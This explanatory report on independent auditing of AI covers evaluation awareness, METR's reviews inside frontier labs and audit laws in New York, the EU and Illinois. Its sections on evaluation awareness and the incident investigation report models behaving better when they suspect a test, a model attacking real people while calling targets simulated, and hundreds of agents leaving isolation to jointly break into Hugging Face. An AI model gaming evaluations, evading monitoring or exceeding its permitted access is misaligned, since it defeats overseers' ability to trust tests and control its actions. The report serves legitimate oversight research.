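Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested, which may change how it behaves. A model can acquire this ability without its developers intending it, unlike Volkswagen's software, which engineers deliberately wrote to detect emissions tests. Proving that the tested model is the one in use would not reveal the problem, because the weights are the same in both settings.

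In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic's own figure for the model is 43%. The two figures are compatible because Anthropic counted only transcripts in which the model's internal activity connected its awareness of a test to a concrete choice it made. By that measure, three other recent Claude models scored between 32% and 36%. Older figures were lower, but researchers measured them in different ways. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) gave 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some experimental models.

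A model may consider that it is being tested without believing it or acting on it. Under Anthropic's written principles, Claude may flag a suspected test but should behave as if the consequences may be real. Suppose a model misbehaves at rate s when it suspects a test and at rate n when it does not. If it suspects a test in a share a of trials and a share u of real uses, the misbehaviour rate in the trials differs from the rate in real use by (a − u)(s − n). AISI's 96% roughly corresponds to a. If s and n are equal, the error is zero however large a is, but without estimates of s and n, nobody can tell how far off the result is. cheema complains that Anthropic's system card gives little or no estimate of how much, or in which direction, awareness changed the model's behaviour.

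A clean result is weaker evidence if the model often suspected it was being tested. After 1,000 trials without a failure, an auditor could normally conclude that the failure rate is below 0.3%. But if the model suspected a test in 960 of those trials, only 40 show how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one, and 40 trials without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 7%.

There is some evidence that awareness of being tested can make a model look better than it is. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) placed Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of the same model, in an environment that tempted it to cheat. It cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment measured agents' behaviour. The same line barely affected the model's predecessor, which cheated in 57% of runs without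 it and 53% with it. This was a couple of days' work on one environment, and peralice calls it very tentative.

By contrast, all six models examined in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) did worse in OpenAI's safety tests than in comparable real use. The study looked at how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it what the test was for did, and correct and incorrect descriptions moved the results in opposite directions. The gap was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly. Auditors therefore cannot assume that a system behaves worse in real use than in tests and allow a margin for it.

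A model's belief that a situation is simulated does not excuse what it does there. During an AISI cybersecurity evaluation in July 2026, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had no part in the test. When Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers advise evaluators to treat such behaviour as important evidence even if the model's reasoning calls the situation a simulation. Newer models behaved better, but according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether this is because they were trained better or because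 they were aware of the test.

### How evaluators respond

Evaluators try to make tests harder to distinguish from real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes how OpenAI takes recent user conversations, removes identifying details and tests how a new model would respond. These conversations are more realistic than invented scenarios, but they cover only what people used earlier models for. Realistic detail may also not be enough, since *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that awareness of being tested depended on whether the task was plausible rather than on how realistic the scenario was.

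Evaluators also read a model's reasoning traces for signs that it suspects a test. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* urges developers to keep these traces readable, because much of what is known about sandbagging comes from them. But a model can act on a suspicion it never writes down, as did a Mythos model cited in *Where we are on evaluation awareness*. Auditors with white-box access can look for the suspicion in the model's internal activity and suppress it to see what changes. Hobbhahn reports that removing awareness in this way increased covert harmful behaviour. Such experiments help to estimate n, the rate that matters most to the public, although altering a model's internal activity may have other effects.

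Data from real use avoids much of the problem. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues that testing before release is still necessary but should no longer be the main safeguard, and that releasing models in stages and monitoring them in use should carry more weight. An outside auditor can monitor a model in use only if the company shares records of what its users and their agents are doing, and those records are among the most private it holds. The evidence also arrives after people have started to rely on the system.

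## What have outside evaluators been able to check inside frontier AI companies?

A few frontier developers have let outsiders read internal documents, question staff and study records of what their AI agents did. The best-documented cases involve METR, a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates frontier models. Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR went from checking one company's written argument to working for weeks inside company offices. The terms on which it could publish also changed during that period.

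### Checking a company's own argument

In 2025 Anthropic wrote a pilot report on sabotage risk, the danger that a model acts on its own in ways that contribute to a later catastrophe, for example by poisoning its successors' training data. The company argued that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. Its main claims were that the models were unreliable at highly complex tasks, could not reliably hide their reasoning on such tasks, and were unlikely to have dangerous goals that persisted across conversations.

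For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied the unredacted report, an internal team's critique of it, sample data from earlier tests, and the evidence behind its decision that Opus 4 had not crossed a safety threshold. METR interviewed key employees and asked Anthropic to confirm a checklist of assumptions that the report's argument depended on. METR also asked whether any employee had blown the whistle about the report. Anthropic's answers to the checklist remain unpublished.

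METR agreed that the risk was low. Its main objection was that Opus 4 might do a good deal of "instinctual" misaligned reasoning that Anthropic's tests would not make obvious. An earlier draft of the review listed 17 minor and 6 significant issues, while the published version lists 9 and 3, partly because Anthropic had dealt with some of them. This private exchange improved Anthropic's report, but readers cannot see most of the problems in the drafts.

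Anthropic also asked METR to comment publicly on the company's redactions. They were fairly small, and METR judged them reasonable. The only ones that mattered to its assessment concerned differences between models, including an estimate of how much more effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) had gone into Opus 4. METR acknowledged that its practices would not be robust to a developer that tried to game the review, so in the terms of the AI Assurance Levels, it was looking for error rather than fraud.

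The next review was much less favourable. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6 automating research and development (R&D) in any field. METR found that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. The report relied partly on an internal survey about use of the model. METR thought the survey was weak evidence about the overall risk because the sample was small, the answer options were coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". The report did not consider that AI could speed up AI research substantially before automating it fully.

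METR still accepted the conclusion because its own tests, and the absence of any public report that Opus 4.6 had automated a key field, suggested that the model could not do so. If METR had relied only on the evidence in Anthropic's report, it would probably have disagreed. Its agreement is therefore less useful to readers than its finding that Anthropic had not shown good grounds for the claim. METR published one review of the report as it first received it and another that covers Anthropic's planned corrections, so outsiders can compare the two. The *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* acknowledges that METR did not examine whether Anthropic was right to leave out the non-public evidence on which the report relied.

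METR benefited from doing its review late, both in this case and in a parallel review of the sabotage risk from Opus 4.6. In the Opus 4.6 review, METR agreed that the risk was very low but not negligible, though it worried that evaluation awareness had weakened Anthropic's tests. It said it would have been less confident if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident, which is evidence an auditor cannot have when it must reach a conclusion before release.

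### Four companies and a silent exit

In these reviews, METR responded to arguments that Anthropic had written. METR itself chose the question for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, published in May. It asked Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI whether AI agents working inside the companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents that runs without human knowledge or permission.

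METR's assessment covered 16 February to 16 March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning traces, and to non-public information about how it used and monitored AI. Because METR examined the companies and not just their released products, it largely avoided portfolio blindness, the mistake of auditing only the most visible system. METR concluded that the companies' AI agents plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small rogue deployments, but could not make those deployments highly robust against security and monitoring. It expected this to change substantially within months.

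None of the companies had the right to approve the public report, whereas some earlier arrangements required METR to submit its reports for review and approval. But METR lists many compromises it made. A company could leave the project silently, for any reason, until it had approved the use of its non-public information. Companies could redact or anonymise their non-public information, and METR disclosed a redaction only if it judged it highly relevant to its conclusions. Some interesting details that supported the main claims were removed without notice. METR also left out a few unflattering claims that it could not solidly defend and that had little bearing on the overall assessment, and it tried not to invite comparisons between the companies.

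The silent exit is probably the most serious of these compromises, because a company that disliked what METR was finding could have left without readers knowing it had taken part. The lack of comparisons is also a loss, since a regulator or customer may care more about which developer is worst than about the four together. METR said that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that this affected the pilot's design and smaller decisions, such as which redactions to contest. It stood by its conclusions and called for clearer disclosure standards in future assessments.

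### Investigating an incident

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR employees and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety group, investigated the break-in. They spent six days on site at OpenAI, according to InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026). They published their findings on 26 August in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

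OpenAI had intended the agents to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a shared message board and about 700 joined the attack, according to findings summarised in Don't Worry About the Vase's *METR and Redwood Offer Holy #%^@ Postmortem Of The HuggingFace Hack* (2026). They posted more than 70,000 messages and files in less than a week. Many set aside their own tasks, and some seem to have joined purely to help the others. According to the same post, OpenAI's own technical report mostly confirmed what people already knew and contained little reflection on the company's decisions or safety culture.

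An incident leaves records, so these investigators could study what agents had done instead of estimating what they might do. Ajeya Cotra, one of the three, writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) that a careful reader's interpretation of the report should be about as good as her own. The team described its methods in an appendix but did not publish its prompts or code, so outsiders cannot repeat the analysis exactly.

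### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's autumn 2026 assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research is the clearest example of what an audit based on records and interviews can verify. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that a METR team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time employees, spent 12 August to 29 October at the company. The team interviewed staff about fifteen times and studied internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. The data included scores for unreleased models, but METR neither requested nor received access to try those models itself, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). Anthropic could decline individual requests, but it gave METR more access than METR had expected.

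Anthropic had already said publicly, in its August 2026 Risk Report, that AI was making its research significantly faster but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI (Benzinga, *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns*, 2026). The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold there. According to Cotra's *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), the company meets the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and can plausibly attribute the increase to AI.

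METR also read the private version of the August report, which was less definite. According to Brinsa, Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two, and the company thought this more likely to be too high than too low. Anthropic also wrote, however, that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". From figures in the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97. This was consistent with the public statement, but a reader of that statement would not have guessed the figure was so close to two. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative.

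In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on 5 November, METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July had been low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. An outsider with only the public report could not have reached that view, and the public did not learn of it for almost three months. On 10 November, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, based on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

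METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day as the review, gives the main estimate. Most of the team judged that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. Part of the evidence was AECI, Anthropic's version of an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score. The table gives the results as Bot Mutiny reports them.

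| Analysis | Rate of improvement, compared with March 2024 to October 2025 |
|---|---|
| METR's overall judgement from all its evidence | About 2 times; a figure near 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised it |
| Main analysis of AECI scores | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| AECI scores under other analysis choices | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Analysis including models from all developers | 1.4 times |

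The confidence interval understates the uncertainty. Brinsa notes that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score, not the choice of models. The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how task difficulty is assumed to be distributed, and METR found that most of these alternative assumptions fit the data about equally well. The estimate is also a ratio of two growth rates, so it would be too high if Anthropic's progress before October 2025 was unusually slow. If a fair baseline were a quarter higher, 1.9 would fall to about 1.5.

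METR suggested that the figure of 1.4 may be lower because the index underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The benchmarks are also increasingly saturated (models already answer most of the questions correctly), which makes further progress harder to measure.

The cause of the acceleration is harder to determine than its size. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it, which is the kind of claim evaluators can settle with internal records. It attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI, with substantial uncertainty, and thought that other factors had probably played a large part in late 2025. In interviews, Anthropic's staff disagreed about how much AI contributed, and one researcher named hiring as probably the biggest factor. In informal polls on the company's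 messaging system, employees said that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. Writing code 12 times faster also would not speed up research by the same amount, because researchers would still have to wait for training runs to finish.

### What readers of the assessment cannot check

Anthropic could redact any non-public information. METR could disclose that there were redactions and say whether its findings depended significantly on the missing material, a right METR describes in an October 2026 statement of its approach. METR reported that Anthropic had redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative for its highest-level conclusions. Anthropic said it aimed to redact confidential information that could speed up other developers.

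METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw but could not describe key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This may be the assessment's most consequential finding, but readers have to take much of it on trust because METR could not describe the details of bottlenecks.

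Outsiders can see Anthropic's acceleration in late 2025 in Epoch's public index, as the pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a thread begun in 2024. OpenAI's models showed a similar doubling in 2024, around the introduction of reasoning models, when AI agents were too weak to have helped much. Anthropic's acceleration might therefore come largely from the same training technique arriving later. This is partly compatible with METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025, but METR thinks that AI had become the main cause by October 2026. Some of the evidence METR used to weigh the explanations is redacted, so outsiders cannot find out whether it rules out nostalgebraist's account.

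Brinsa quotes METR as saying that the redactions leave readers relying on its judgement "much more than would be ideal". Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder responsible for its safety policy, accepted that the redactions made the work harder to check but defended them as protecting commercially sensitive information. He also said many of METR's conclusions matched his own. His agreement is reassuring about METR's competence, but outsiders have not seen the evidence and still have only METR's and Anthropic's word for it.

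Six weeks before the assessment appeared, Cotra, writing in a personal capacity, argued that evaluators should produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are mostly too vague to verify. Readers would still have to trust that an evaluator was not lying, but they could judge its scientific reasoning for themselves and tell a competent evaluator from an overly friendly one. The Hugging Face investigation came close to this standard. The assessment at Anthropic fell well short of it, probably because details of how a company makes faster progress are far more useful to its rivals than the messages its agents posted.

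### Who pays, who chooses and who redacts

METR took no payment from Anthropic for the eleven-week assessment, but it did receive free use of Anthropic's models, mostly for analysing data. METR says that the companies it has worked with have also provided access and tokens for its research and engineering. METR would score very well on the usual tests of independence in financial auditing, such as what share of an auditor's fees comes from one client.

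However, those tests were designed for auditors who depend on fees, whereas METR needs companies to grant it access. According to Bot Mutiny, METR acknowledged that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access. An unpaid evaluator can therefore have much the same reason to soften its criticism as one that wants its contract renewed. Staff may also have personal reasons to do so. One member of the assessment team had discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and declined it. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work.

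Independent funding is uncommon in the wider field. *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* maps every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to its evaluator and funders. Of the 519 evaluations, 68% were internal and about 166 were not. The same third parties recur across developers, and some receive money from developers they help evaluate. A small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources provides much of the funding. The study covers only evaluations cited in system cards, so it can miss reviews published elsewhere. It also counts a ten-minute test the same as an investigation lasting weeks.

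Companies also choose their evaluators. Anthropic announced on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access and was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity group, and the consultancy Accenture. Its criteria include expertise and independence, which includes the requirement that an evaluator should hold no equity in the company it evaluates. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), six METR employees received company equipment and workspace, while Anthropic kept the authority to require redactions of certain sensitive findings.

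Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared such teams to the supervisors whom regulators embed in banks. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, rejects the comparison because Anthropic could revoke any authority METR has over it. Gyges also argues that METR is too small for the job and too close to the people it examines. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with comparable ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. But few people outside this social circle currently know enough about frontier models to do the work, so strict independence rules could leave the field with evaluators who are independent but easily fooled.

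### How government testers differ

The UK AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation within NIST, avoid some of these problems. Taxpayers fund them, so they do not need money from developers or donors. They can also use classified information about weapons and cyberattacks that a nonprofit could not lawfully see.

Even so, their access has depended largely on the companies' agreement. In August 2024 the American institute, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that let it test major new models before and after release. Neither institute was set up as a regulator that could block a release. Both answer to ministers or officials, whose priorities can change, and unlike a nonprofit, they have national security reasons to withhold results. Government testing may therefore reduce the conflict of interest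 without letting the public see more of the evidence.

The British institute has published results that were awkward for developers, including its finding that Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people during a test. METR, a private evaluator, lists a partnership with the British institute, membership of a NIST consortium and technical help for the European AI Office, so its methods and the governments' are not entirely separate checks on a company.

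### The cases for and against relying on voluntary access

The best argument for voluntary access is its record. METR has published a finding that a company's evidence did not support its safety claim, a detailed account of hundreds of agents attacking another firm, and a judgement that Anthropic might have crossed a threshold when it told the public it had not. The companies gave METR access knowing that it might publish such findings. Voluntary access is also quick to arrange, and it lets evaluators and companies try out methods before any law prescribes them. The terms have improved in some respects. By November 2026 METR could tell readers whether its findings depended significantly on redacted evidence, which it had done only at its own discretion in the report on four companies.

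But the amount withheld has not fallen. Anthropic's redactions in October 2025 were small enough for METR to endorse them, while those in November 2026 covered most of the important evidence. A company can also narrow the investigation. Bot Mutiny reports that midway through the eleven weeks, before METR had reached any conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its computing power between safety and capabilities. The check would have helped outsiders judge whether the company was investing in safety as it said. Anthropic had no obligation to complete it or to give METR another chance.

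Follow-up on evaluators' findings is also weak. In a three-week exercise at OpenAI, METR and Redwood Research found vulnerabilities in the system that monitored the company's internal agents. According to Bot Mutiny, OpenAI says it has patched the vulnerabilities that affected production, but METR has not verified this.

Voluntary access also distorts what the public sees. Anthropic has attracted much of METR's published criticism in part because it has let METR read so much. A developer that gives outsiders no access will not receive a review finding its evidence inadequate, and a casual reader might take the lack of criticism for a good sign. If outsiders punish the companies that grant access, other developers will have less reason to do the same. A legal duty on every frontier developer would remove this disadvantage if it also specified what the auditor may see and publish.

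## Do audits required by law find what they are meant to find?

New York City's Local Law 144, the most closely studied law of this kind, has required independent audits of automated hiring tools since July 2023. Every year, an employer that uses such a tool for hiring or promotion must have an independent auditor compare the tool's results for candidates of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also publish a summary of the audit on its website and tell candidates that it uses the tool. The city can fine employers up to $1,500 per violation per day.

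New York City's AI hiring law covers only some automated hiring tools. According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), a tool counts only if the employer relies exclusively on its output, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule a human judgment. An employer whose recruiters read a software ranking alongside the CVs may therefore decide that its tool is exempt. According to PYMNTS's *Cornell University Finds Few Companies Disclosing AI Influence on Hiring*, the original proposal would have covered most automated hiring tools, but some employers say theirs fall outside the final version.

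### How to calculate an impact ratio

An impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 200 men and 30 of 150 women. The men's rate is 25% and the women's is 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.25 = 0.80. US federal agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a selection method harms a group. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. The tool just satisfies it, but selecting one fewer woman would lower the ratio to 0.77.

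Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.3 and keep using the tool without breaking this law, although a rejected applicant might have a claim under separate discrimination law.

Chance can change the ratio a lot when groups are small. In the example, a standard 95% confidence interval for the women's ratio runs from about 0.54 to 1.19, so in the long run the tool might select women at anywhere from about half the men's rate to slightly above it. In a group of ten applicants, one decision changes the selection rate by ten percentage points. The law lets auditors leave out groups that make up less than 2% of the data. This avoids some meaningless ratios, but in an audit of 50,000 applicants it could exclude a group of 999 people.

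Employers often don't know an applicant's sex or race. Suppose the tool also assessed 50 women whose sex nobody recorded. If it rejected them all, the women's selection rate would be 30 out of 200, or 15%, and their impact ratio would fall to 0.60. If it selected them all, the women's rate would be 40%, and men would be the disadvantaged group, with a ratio of 0.63. The auditor must report how many people the calculation leaves out, but the published ratio would be 0.80 in both cases.

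An auditor may also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose a larger company used it to select 200 of 1,000 men and 220 of 1,000 women. In the combined data, the tool selects 21.7% of women and 20.8% of men. The first employer can publish this result even though, in its own data, the tool selects women at a lower rate than men.

Some tools score candidates but don't select any. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median of the whole sample. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above it, the ratio is 1, which indicates parity. But an employer might interview only the 20 highest scorers. If 15 of them are men and five are women, the ratio for interviews is 0.33.

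A perfect ratio doesn't show that a tool is good at choosing employees, since software that picked people at random would also have a ratio close to 1 for any large group. The law does not require the auditor to check whether the tool predicts job performance, and the ratio covers only sex, race and ethnicity. According to research cited in *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025), industry lobbying helped to keep disability, pregnancy and age out of the law.

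### What the published audits contain

Researchers at first found very few of the audits. For *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found 13 different audit reports and 13 notices to candidates. Of the 386 impact ratios in those reports, 96% were above 0.8. They chose the term "null compliance" because an outsider cannot tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law or has no tool that the law covers. A regulator could find out by asking the employer, but a job applicant usually can't.

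Gerchick and colleagues then tried to collect every audit published between July 2023 and early November 2024. The search took six researchers hundreds of hours, partly because the city had no public register of audits. They found 44 reports containing 116 audits, each covering one tool for one type of position. About 2% of the Fortune 500, the largest American companies by revenue, had published an audit. More than 98% of these companies use software to manage job applications, but not all such software makes or influences decisions, so the share that broke the law is unknown.

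In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All of these low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. The 53% figure is compatible with the earlier finding that 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because an audit can report up to 23 ratios: two for sex, seven for race or ethnicity, and 14 for the combinations. If each ratio had an independent 4% chance of being low, 61% of audits reporting all 23 would contain at least one low ratio. Some of the low ratios are probably noise from small groups and others may reflect real discrimination, but the law doesn't require anyone to find out which.

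Missing data made many of the good results doubtful. In 83% of the audits, the auditor lacked the race or sex of some applicants. The researchers calculated that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8 if all of these applicants belonged to the group in question, an assumption they acknowledged is extreme. When they assumed instead that these applicants resembled the known ones, the share fell to 28%.

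Most reports used records of real applicants, but 16% used "test data", which the law allows when there is too little real data. At least one auditor generated the applicants' scores with a random-number function, so the result had no apparent connection to how the tool affected anyone. Another set of test data produced identical selection rates for every group.

When audits pooled data from several employers, readers often could not tell how much of the data, if any, came from the employer that posted the audit. JetBlue, Pfizer, Citizens and Burlington each posted reports on HireVue's tools that were produced by DCI Consulting Group and probably included results from the same underlying analyses. Pooling is lawful and may explain the overlap.

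Auditors also calculated impact ratios differently. By the law's definition, an impact ratio cannot exceed 1, but 54% of the audits contained one that did, mostly because auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison. The rules also let auditors exclude particular periods of historical data if they disclose the exclusion. An auditor who wanted to please a client could try several periods and report the most flattering one. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* describes how the rules leave the auditor to decide how to gain access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

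One auditor judged whether tools "passed" its standards even when it lacked demographic data on the vast majority of applicants. Gerchick and colleagues found no published audit in which this auditor failed a tool. Failed audits may exist but go unpublished, because an employer with a bad result can stop using the tool or decide that the law does not cover it. The published audits are therefore likely to make the tools in use look better than they are.

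Some of the criticism comes from auditors. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025) list problems with data, the groups covered and the impact ratio. They work for an auditing firm that built software to automate these audits, so they have a commercial interest in the rules, but their list largely agrees with what academic researchers found.

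### How the city enforced the law

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published an audit of the department's work from July 2023 to June 2025 and called its enforcement ineffective. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's hotline to complain about hiring tools, three quarters of the calls never reached the department, and one caller was told to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law.

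The department had also reviewed 32 companies' published audits and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations. Timko and Schmidt write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that these concerned the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and public posting. Both work for DCI, which conducts audits that the law requires.

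The comparison reflects badly on the department, but it doesn't give a violation rate for New York employers. The Comptroller described the violations as potential ones, and one company may account for several. The 32 companies also came from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by academics and the American Civil Liberties Union, so the sample could not have included an employer that had ignored the law entirely.

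The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had limited resources. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part, promising better handling of complaints and more use of the city's technical staff. It declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding violations without a complaint, or to commit to investigating all the potential violations. The low number of complaints is weak evidence of compliance, because applicants who do not know that software rejected them have no reason to complain.

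Enforcement became more ambitious in 2026 under a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the department has gained money, staff and a research and analytics division, and that algorithmic decision-making is one of its early priorities. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*, published in October, says that Levine wants to enforce existing laws against technology companies. More capable staff could catch missing or careless audits. But an employer can comply fully and still publish a pooled ratio that reveals little about its own hiring, and only a change in the rules would fix that.

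Other states have taken different routes. Since January 2026, it has been a civil rights violation in Illinois for an employer to use AI that has a discriminatory effect, whether or not anyone has audited it. Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) explains that Connecticut will require employers to notify applicants about AI hiring tools from October 2027 but will not require bias audits. Courts there may consider evidence of anti-bias testing when judging a discrimination claim. This gives employers a reason to test seriously, whereas an employer in New York meets its duty by publishing a ratio, good or bad. But an applicant in Connecticut may have to bring a claim before seeing any test results.

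### Audits of large online platforms in the EU

The EU's Digital Services Act gives auditors a much more open question. It requires online platforms and search engines with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess each year whether their services create systemic risks, such as the spread of illegal content or harm to elections, fundamental rights or children. The assessment must consider their recommendation algorithms. The company must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks and pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. The auditor's opinion can be positive, positive with comments or negative. After either of the last two, the company has one month to explain what it will change or why it won't.

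New York's auditors calculate a precise number, but people may learn little about discrimination from it. A platform's auditor has to judge whether, for example, a company's measures against election interference were effective. The law sets no numerical test for this, so two competent auditors could disagree. The platform also gives the auditor the benchmarks it uses to monitor its own compliance, and an auditor who adopts them is measuring the company against a standard it chose.

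The Act is stricter about who may audit. A firm cannot audit a platform if it has sold that platform other services related to the audited matters in the past 12 months, and it must promise not to sell any for 12 months after the audit. It may not audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row, and its fee cannot depend on the result. These rules address the problem that arose at Enron, but the platform still chooses and pays the firm.

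In July 2024, the European Commission told X that its verification badges, advertising archive and restrictions on researchers seemed to break the law, and in December 2025 it fined the company €120 million over them. The Commission reached its preliminary view through its own investigation, before the first audit reports appeared in late 2024. Audits can still give a regulator leads, but this case depended on investigators with their own legal powers.

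### What an auditor must check in Illinois

On 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first American state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the California and New York laws have no equivalent requirement. A large frontier developer must hire an independent auditor every year, starting on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after it first qualifies, whichever is later. A company qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations and, together with its affiliates, had over $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year.

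The auditor checks compliance with one section of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, often called SB 315. That section requires the developer to publish a "frontier AI framework" and follow it. In the framework, the developer describes how it identifies dangerous capabilities, decides whether to release a model, protects unreleased weights and manages risks from models it uses internally. The section also requires the developer to produce a report with each new model that includes summaries of its risk assessments.

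The audit therefore mostly checks whether the company did what it said it would do. The Act lists the topics a framework must cover but sets no limit on acceptable risk. A developer could set a high threshold for dangerous capabilities, follow its procedure and receive a clean audit for a model that a more cautious developer would not release. A more ambitious framework contains more commitments that a developer could fail to meet, which may encourage companies to promise less. However, any company that weakens its framework must publish the change and a justification within 30 days.

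The Act bans developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. This ban is in the section that the auditor checks, so the auditor may have to compare a public claim of low risk with the evidence behind it, as METR did at Anthropic by agreement. The Act defines "catastrophic risk" narrowly. It covers only single incidents that kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, through weapons of mass destruction, unsupervised attacks or crimes by a model, or a model that escapes control. A clean audit is therefore no evidence about whether the same model discriminates between job applicants.

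#### The auditor's independence and access

The auditor must have "demonstrated competence", including experience of employing or contracting with experts in frontier model safety. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment cannot depend on the audit's result. But the Act does not define a financial interest, so it is unclear whether a large consulting contract would count. It also does not limit how many years in a row a developer can hire the same firm. Illinois has created no body to license auditors or inspect their work, and it tells them to follow "generally accepted auditing standards", which do not yet exist for frontier AI.

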